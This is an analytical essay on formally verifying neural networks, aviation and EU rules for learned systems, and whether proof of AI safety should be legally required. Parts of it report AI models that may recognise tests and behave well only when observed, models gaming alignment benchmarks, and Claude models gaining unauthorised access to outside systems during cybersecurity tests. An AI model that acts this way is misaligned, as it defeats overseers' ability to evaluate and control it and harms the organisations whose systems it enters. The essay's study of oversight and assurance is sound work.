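Computer scientists had a similar dispute long before anyone verified neural networks. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They argued that proofs about programs would never earn the same trust, because they are so long and tedious that nobody would read them.

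Proof checkers resolve much of this objection. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof about software libraries, but a much smaller program can check every line, and people can examine that program closely. The objection still applies to specifications, because a checker can't test whether a specification matches what its author meant. People have to read it and argue about it, much as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described for theorems.

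James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). People can prove theorems about a program's text because it is a mathematical object, but running the program is a physical process, and only observation can show that the machine behaves as the theorem assumes. Dickson's argument extends this point from the machine to the world around it.

Proofs are still useful under Fetzer's distinction, because many failures come from the design. The faulty division instruction in Intel's Pentium was a design error, so it affected every chip built as designed, and trying to prove the design correct could have revealed it before manufacture. Bit flips in memory don't come from the design, so engineers have to estimate how often they happen by observing real machines.

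## What existing safety rules require

Aviation regulators have accepted mathematical proof as evidence about ordinary software for more than a decade. The main rules in force for learned systems neither require nor forbid proof. They rely mostly on tests and development records. Non-binding European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring formal methods, but only for one step after training.

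### Proof in aircraft software

Developers usually certify aircraft software under the DO-178C standard. A safety assessment first gives each function a level based on the worst effect its failure could have: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C) or minor (D). More critical levels require more evidence.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some of the usual reviews and tests with a proof. They must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, use a sound method, and justify every assumption, including those about the computer. A tool like SobolBox, which only samples outputs, would not qualify. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware, for the reason Fetzer gave. American and European regulators accept DO-178C and its supplements as one way to comply, so developers can choose whether to use proof.

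This system doesn't work well for trained networks. DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and that a single test can exercise all the code. One run of the small network, for example, can execute every multiplication without testing the corner where the output exceeds 1.99. A proof under DO-333 can show that the program multiplies inputs by weights correctly, but not that the weights are good.

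### EASA's guidance for learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This guidance is not binding by itself, but the agency can apply its objectives to a particular project. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight, and only if the weights of their models stay fixed after approval.

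The guidance also limits how critical a learned component can be. EASA will initially accept components trained on labelled examples only if they are at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only if they are at level D. It set these limits because there is little operating experience and some of the hardest objectives have no agreed method of compliance yet.

The developer has to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component must work. This corresponds to a verifier's domain. The trained model must be stable throughout the domain and robust in adverse conditions. The suggested evidence is mainly tests, including tests on extreme cases, inputs from outside the domain and inputs chosen to fool the model. Performance tests should also cover all pairs of the parameters that define the domain. A test set can cover every pair and still miss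 a fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values together, which a proof over the whole domain would not miss.

EASA's guidance discusses formal methods at two main points. For robustness, it calls them promising but apparently limited to "local evaluations". That was already too pessimistic for small networks, since the proofs about ACAS Xu cover wide ranges of encounters, but it fairly describes most work on images. The guidance also suggests using a solver to find inputs that fool the model and adding them to the training data, which is meant to improve the network but doesn't prove anything about it.

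The second point comes after training, when developers convert the model to another format, optimise it and turn it into a program for the aircraft's computer. They have to verify that these changes preserved the model's required properties, and EASA expects that "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" will be necessary. A developer could meet this objective by proving that the outputs of the original and converted networks never differ by more than a set tolerance. But EASA mentions formal methods only as an example, and verifying the conversion does not show that the original network was safe.

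*IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives. It does not recommend any particular tool.

EASA's guidance covers a network's internals under explainability. Engineers, investigators and authorities should be able to get reliable information about how the system produces its results, but this requirement sets no limit on activations or mechanisms. If the developer can't explain the network well enough, EASA can still accept it with other protection, such as a monitor that checks the outputs and switches to a conventional backup.

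Binding rules may follow. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed third version of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), which also covers reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators could ask applicants about the data, the evidence for normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the developer verified robustness. It doesn't suggest asking for a proof. EASA also says that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, which matters if AI agents write proofs. A certificate checked by a separate program seems to fit this principle, though the paper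 doesn't discuss certificates.

### The joint standard and the American approach

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working since 2019 on a common standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before use. The highest level the draft permits for aircraft is C, as in the European guidance. For air traffic control systems on the ground, it allows components one level more critical than EASA does.

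If the safety assessment assigns a more critical level, the developer can't use the standard. The draft concentrates on the development process, from requirements, data and training to verification and integration into the aircraft. The presentation treats machine learning safety as meeting set performance thresholds, with some errors accepted. Proving that no input in the domain breaks a limit is a different aim, although a developer could pursue both.

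The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. Documents on example uses and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. Its concern about the joint standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

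- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a change in the input changes the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A verifier can bound the fifth of these, the quantity that a sensitivity cap limits, over a whole domain. It can also prove bounds on the outputs for every input in the intended conditions. Expected error and confidence need statistical evidence because they depend on how often different inputs occur.

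Collins Aerospace has already taken a learned component through this process. A small neural network recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore it, so the function is only level D. Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, the conditions it is intended for, its data and its training. The FAA then approved a document explaining how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet.

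### An international standard for proofs about robustness

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to choose a method, apply it and manage the results over a system's life. The properties it covers include stability (whether the answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs), sensitivity (how much the output can change), relevance (how much each input contributes to the answer) and reachability (which states a system can get into).

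The standard gives developers and auditors common terms for these proofs. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) set out to align the agency's definitions with those in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, and listed formal methods alongside statistical and empirical ones. But the standard is voluntary and does not specify how robust a medical scanner or an aircraft component has to be. It covers properties of inputs and outputs. The same methods can bound hidden activations, but the standard doesn't require this.

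### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests measures such as backups to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

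The Act doesn't require proof of any of this. Developers must test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, a requirement that suits statistical evidence better than a claim about every input. Before selling a system, they must also prepare technical documentation that describes its general logic, architecture, main design choices and training data, and includes signed test reports. This documentation gives an authority information about the system's internals but places no limits on them. A developer could include a proof in it as evidence of robustness.

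Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties. These duties include evaluating the model and deliberately trying to make it fail, but again don't require proof.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but under its original text the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

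The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft. EASA explains that Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, and that the agency's proposed specifications would add the requirements to aviation rules.

The United States has no comparable general law at federal level, and bills in Congress create no obligations until they pass.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it mainly concerns | Place of formal proof |
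|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | An accepted way to meet binding safety rules | Code and development process | Can replace some reviews and tests |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Not binding unless applied to a project | Process and outputs, with information about internals | Promising for robustness; given as an example of what conversion will need |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Process and performance | No requirement in the 2025 presentation |
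| FAA project agreement | Applies to the project concerned | Outputs and data | Possible evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Outputs | The subject of the standard |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, in phases | Outputs and process, with documentation of internals | Possible evidence |

### A submission for a collision-avoidance network

If a network like those of ACAS Xu were the only system in an aircraft telling the pilot which way to turn, a wrong advisory could cause a collision, so the safety assessment would probably put the network at level A or B. EASA would not initially accept it, however many properties the developer had proved. The joint standard wouldn't be available either.

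A less critical version might be possible. Suppose the network only suggests gentle early turns, a conventional system still issues the urgent warnings, and the safety assessment arrives at level C. Under the objectives in EASA's guidance, the developer would need to submit roughly the following:

1. A description of what the network and the pilot each do, with a safety assessment of wrong or missing suggestions.
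2. The permitted ranges of the five inputs, and the requirements the network has to meet within them. One could be the property about a distant, slow intruder.
3. The training and test data, with evidence that they are correct and cover those ranges. If the network imitates a table of advisories, the correct answers come from the table.
4. A record of training that shows how much the result changes with different data or random starting weights, and an estimate of how well the network will perform on new inputs.
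5. Evidence that the trained network meets its requirements, is stable throughout the domain and copes with adverse conditions.
6. Evidence that the program on the aircraft preserves the trained network's properties, along with the usual software and hardware evidence.
7. Plans for explaining suggestions to the pilot, recording data in flight and detecting problems in service, with a backup if the other evidence leaves too much risk.

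Proofs would mainly contribute to the fifth and sixth items. The developer could supply the network file, the VNN-LIB queries, the verifier's results and any certificates the tool can produce. An auditor could then rerun the queries or check the certificates without repeating the training. If the verifier assumes exact arithmetic, the developer also has to show that rounding on the aircraft's computer can't make the network violate the limits.

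A failed proof would also matter, especially if the verifier finds a counterexample, as verifiers have for some claims about the ACAS Xu networks. The developer can then retrain the network, narrow the permitted inputs or change the requirement, but would have to justify changing the requirement in the safety assessment. Leaving out the counterexample and reporting a good average test score instead would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

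For the FAA, the developer could arrange much of the same material under the six characteristics. The altitude network is a useful precedent for the submission's form, but it was level D, so it does not show what evidence would be enough at level C.

Neither regulator would ask for a limit on the network's hidden units. The developer could still add one as a requirement, for example to keep an activation within the range seen in testing. Under EASA's objectives, every requirement on the learned component needs verification, so the developer would have to show that the limit holds.

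## Should verifiable design be required by law?

Current rules let developers decide whether to prove anything about a learned system. Several researchers want the law to require more for high-stakes AI, but their proposals differ so much that an argument for one may not support another.

### What a mandate could require

The mildest version of such a law would require companies to prove a few stated limits, such as that an off-switch always works. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes close to this. Its chapter *Engineering the future* calls for a large government initiative to develop ways of proving whether an AI system has such a feature. That would fund research, but it wouldn't require any company to prove anything.

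A different proposal is to use models whose reasoning people can easily follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should come from interpretable models, not black boxes with a separate explanation attached. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) would allow a black box in such decisions only where it is "absolutely necessary", which it says may never be the case. Interpretable models are often easy to verify, but a developer could comply with such a rule without proving anything about the model.

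Other researchers would prohibit systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show with high confidence that a system is safe. A formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification would count. Where neither is possible, the paper would accept an estimate of that bound that becomes more accurate with more computation.

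Aguirre proposes a licensing scheme based on a similar idea. It sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need independent audits and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A system strong in all three, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would need government approval before training. Before release, it would also need a safety case "guaranteeing bounded risk of major harm". Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability together with a reason to believe it, so a proof is not required.

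Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strictest law. Their plan in *Provably safe systems* would legally require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code carrying a proof of compliance with safety standards. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a somewhat weaker rule, that AGI should be illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds.

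The law could also require proof only for the systems around the model. In Windfall Trust's *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposes "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before allowing an action, whatever AI system requested it.

The general case for a mandate rests on five premises:

1. Some failures are too costly to learn from.
2. Testing cannot rule them out, especially in systems that may recognise a test.
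3. Proof can rule out some of them.
4. Developers will not pay for proof unless the law requires it.
5. AI is making proof cheap enough to require.

### Failures too costly to learn from

Engineers have often learned from disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Society could recover from bridge collapses, but it might not survive the first serious failure of an AI system far more capable than people.

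Critics reply that nobody has seen a failure of that kind, and that planning for it can distract from harms that are already happening. In AI Now Institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, managing director Sarah Myers West says that AI companies talk about hypothetical future systems in a way that postpones accountability. Delaying AGI also has drawbacks. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive without it, but points out that people can still build it later if somebody finds a way to guarantee its safety.

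That asymmetry is a good reason for caution about irreversible harm, but it doesn't apply to most of the AI systems that regulators deal with. A bank, for example, can reverse a wrong credit decision and compensate the applicant. The asymmetry therefore supports a mandate for only a small group of systems.

### What testing can rule out

Testing can bound how often a system fails, but showing that the rate is very low takes an enormous amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without needing help, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of passing the same test. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles. Showing at the same confidence that a system causes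 fewer than one disaster per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a disaster, or about 340,000 years.

The result also holds only if later conditions resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

A system that recognises tests is a worse problem, because more testing doesn't help. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher who was an early developer of the proof checker Lean, warns that models are becoming too aware of their situation for tests to show how they would behave without human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the benchmark.

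Even real incidents can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The incidents therefore don't show what the models would have done if they had known that the targets were real.

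The best objection to this premise is that regulators approve drugs on statistical evidence, without requiring mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves compare their plan to drug approval, but that comparison supports requiring strong evidence, not proof.

However, a language model might behave well only while somebody is testing it, which a drug cannot do. The premise that testing is not enough is therefore convincing for models that can recognise tests. It is also convincing for very rare failures, but weak for a simple credit model, whose error rate a bank can measure on past applications.

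### What proof can rule out

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is necessary for safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, something must be able to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find the violation.

This reasoning is valid for a fixed machine, but a regulator can learn only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. The limit of 2.5 on the small network was true before anybody proved it, and the shortest proof of a true limit may be too long to write down. The argument shows that a safe system has a proof in principle, but not that every system without a known proof is unsafe.

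Others doubt that anything important about AGI can be proved. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who doubts anyone could prove that an AGI would never stray far from its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computation. Goertzel adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dickson's objection that we lack good models of bodies and societies also supports this doubt.

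These objections are strong against a promise that an AI system will never harm anyone, but they have little force against a proof that a machine refuses every DNA sequence on a list, or that a given input cannot influence a given output. The premise is only that proof can rule out some failures, and existing proofs already establish this.

### Who would pay for proof

Companies sometimes pay for proof voluntarily, as Intel did after its costly division bug and Anthropic did for open-source software. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

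But Intel paid for its own bug, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that built the system. A developer that spends a year on proofs may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a legal requirement to change these incentives, much as drug regulation leads companies to invest in clinical trials.

Liability could create a similar incentive without prescribing a method. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that their developers would pay for harm even if they were not negligent. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability rules by proving that its system is safe, or by showing through a risk analysis that the expected harm is negligible.

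For ordinary harms, liability seems better than a mandate because developers can choose the cheapest evidence that works. It is less suitable for catastrophes, since no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Omohundro also argues in *Regulating AGI* that AGIs could hide their origins, leaving victims with nobody to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants licensing used instead.

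### How cheap proof has become

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon prove properties of programs much faster than people can. AI-written proofs about software have since confirmed this. Tegmark and Omohundro expected it partly because AI can split a long proof into shorter ones. If every step offers two choices, a proof of 40 steps has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of 20 steps have about two million in total.

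Limits on a large network remain hard to prove even as proofs about software get easier, because there are many cases to check and the bounds are loose. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that an AI system extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, so that the proof is about the code rather than the network.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained a network to add binary numbers and an automatic method turned it into a Python program. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training examples.

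But addition has an exact definition and people already knew how to do it, and neither is true of most of what a language model has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro also admit that an AI system may need intelligence at the level of AGI to convert its own black-box knowledge into code, in which case such a system might come too late. Their other option is for a second AI system to study the first one's network. The premise is currently true of ordinary software, but it is still a forecast about knowledge inside large networks.

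### Harms that nobody can specify

A law requiring verifiable design needs a specification to verify against, and none exists for many of the harms that worry people most. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "causing harm" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several definitions at once, or a probability distribution over definitions.

Using several definitions of harm would help where they fail in different ways. If a gatekeeper rejected any plan that counted as harmful under at least one of ten definitions, a harmful plan would get through only if none of the ten covered it. But the gatekeeper would also reject every harmless plan that any definition wrongly counted as harmful, and all ten might fail to cover a new kind of manipulation.

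Regulators could avoid the problem by requiring proof only where they can state the limit. This would work, but it would make the mandate much narrower. For example, the mandate would cover commands a system sends to a drug pump but not lies it tells a patient.

### A requirement that works as a ban

Nobody can prove that the activations of a frontier language model, one of the most capable models, stay within a given limit for every prompt. A law that required such a proof before release would in effect ban all of these models.

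Some supporters would welcome a requirement that acted as a ban. Aguirre hopes strict liability will lead companies to delay developing full AGI until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. Tegmark wants developing it without quantitative bounds to be illegal. They may be right, but lawmakers should then debate the ban openly, including what people would lose and whether other countries would follow.

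A proof requirement would also be a clumsy way to impose a ban, because regulators and developers could argue for years about which specification is good enough. Inspectors can count computing operations more easily, so Aguirre proposes limits of 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second in use. An international agency could raise these limits if that became safe, for instance once provable guarantees exist. Aguirre acknowledges that they would become less useful as algorithms improve.

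### Easy proofs and false confidence

If companies can choose what to prove, they will tend to choose something easy. A developer could prove that a suspicious activation stays below 0.1 by rescaling the weights. West similarly fears that licensing in general would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on as before without real liability.

The regulator can remedy this by choosing the property and the domain before the company trains the model. For an internal limit, the regulator would also have to fix the scale. Publishing the specification would let outsiders look for loopholes. All this requires considerable expertise, which regulators may not have.

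Even an unproved specification can be useful. Cotra complains that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others can verify or falsify. A VNN-LIB query is such a claim, and anyone with access to the network can try to falsify it.

A good specification can still mislead people who haven't read it. Buyers may take "verified" to mean "safe", and a hospital might reduce its own checks because a vendor has a certificate. Test results can mislead in the same way, but people probably trust the word "proof" more. The law could require every certificate to state in plain language what it covers and what it assumes, and ban companies from advertising a proof of one property as a proof of safety. That would reduce the problem, although people ignore warnings on many other products.

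### Worse models

Networks that are easier to verify are often less accurate, and inaccuracy can hurt people. Suppose an unverified cancer detector misses 300 of every 10,000 tumours, and a verifiable replacement misses 500. Requiring the replacement would lead to 200 more missed tumours per 10,000, so it would reduce harm overall only if the failures ruled out by the proof would have done more harm than that.

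Supporters dispute that verifiable systems must perform worse. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* advises developers of high-stakes systems to aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says most people never try. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than ordinary code at learning, but not at running what they have learned, so verified code that does the same job need not be slower or less capable. Tegmark adds that most of a large language model's parameters store facts. Developers might therefore move the facts into a database and verify only the much smaller part that contains algorithms.

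These arguments are plausible for decisions based on a short table of facts about a person. For images and text, the methods tried so far have usually made models less accurate or more expensive, and the demonstration with binary addition is little evidence about whether that will change. A law could require developers to compare the best verifiable model with the best alternative and justify their choice. Companies would then have to consider verifiable designs, but doctors would not be forced to use a worse detector.

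### Other safeguards and METR's reviews

Money spent on proof can't be spent on monitoring, security or outside review, which might prevent more harm. The argument therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards work. The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the risk that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. One is that severe misalignment that is always present but unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but two of these conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they would fail for different reasons, but these might fail together, because models that recognise tests could distort both the current assessment and the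 company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

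The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed while the company was checking it.

METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top scores on most of the tests. By November, METR had much more access, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they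 had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

If the main reason to think current models are safe is that their abilities are limited, that reason will weaken as models improve. METR's findings are therefore good evidence that current assurance will not be enough for much more capable models, but they are not evidence that proof could replace it. A verifier cannot check whether unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", because nobody has written that claim as a formula.

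For frontier models, rules that give outside evaluators access would probably do more good now than a duty to prove limits on activations. Outside review has already helped in at least one case. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three. It found a fourth only because, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

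### An aircraft controller, a credit model and a language model

The arguments lead to different results for different systems:

| | Aircraft controller | Credit-scoring model | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one failure too costly to learn from? | Yes, if it can cause a collision | Rarely | Possibly, as models become more capable |
| Can testing give enough assurance? | Not for very rare failures | Mostly | Not if the model recognises tests |
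| Can people specify the main harms? | Many of them | Some of them | Few of them |
| Can current tools prove the limits? | Yes, for small networks | Yes, for simple models | Only for the architecture and the surrounding systems |

The case for a mandate is strongest for an aircraft controller like ACAS Xu. Current tools can quickly prove or disprove the standard properties of its networks, so compliance would take little effort. A mandate would also require the developer to address every counterexample before the aircraft flew. Regulators could require a proof for every safety requirement that engineers can write as a formula, in addition to the usual tests.

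A proof about single advisories could still create false confidence, because it doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. The requirement might also be impossible to meet for a larger network that reads camera images. The developer could then put a simple, verified program between the network and the controls, or use a conventional system instead. Either restriction would be reasonable where a mistake could kill hundreds of people.

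A credit model calls for something closer to Rudin's proposal. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's risk as

risk = 2 × (missed payments in the past year) + 3 (if debts exceed 40 percent of income) + 1 (if no account is older than two years)

and refuses anyone with a risk of 5 or more. All the numbers are positive, so another missed payment can never lower the risk. That one sentence is a proof for every possible applicant. Someone with one missed payment and high debts scores 5, and can see that the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payment.

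Requiring such a proof would add almost no burden, but it wouldn't make the model fair. The bank could add 2 points for living in certain postcodes, and the proof would still hold even if those postcodes closely matched an ethnic group. Regulators would need to use statistics to check how the model treats real groups of applicants. If a black box predicted defaults much better, they would also have to weigh its accuracy against the applicant's ability to understand and challenge a refusal. An interpretable model may be only slightly less accurate, and the bank can measure the difference before choosing.

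The developer of a frontier language model could not prove limits on the model's activations, but could comply with a cap on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between two readable points. A regulator would need legal access to the model's architecture to check its depth.

Proof would also be useful for the systems around the model. The misconfiguration behind the four Claude incidents is a good example, because engineers can describe a test network's connections and firewall rules exactly. A law could require developers to prove, before each dangerous test, that the configuration gives the model no route to the internet. Someone would still have to check that the real machines matched the configuration, but neither the proof nor the check would require understanding the model or trusting its behaviour.
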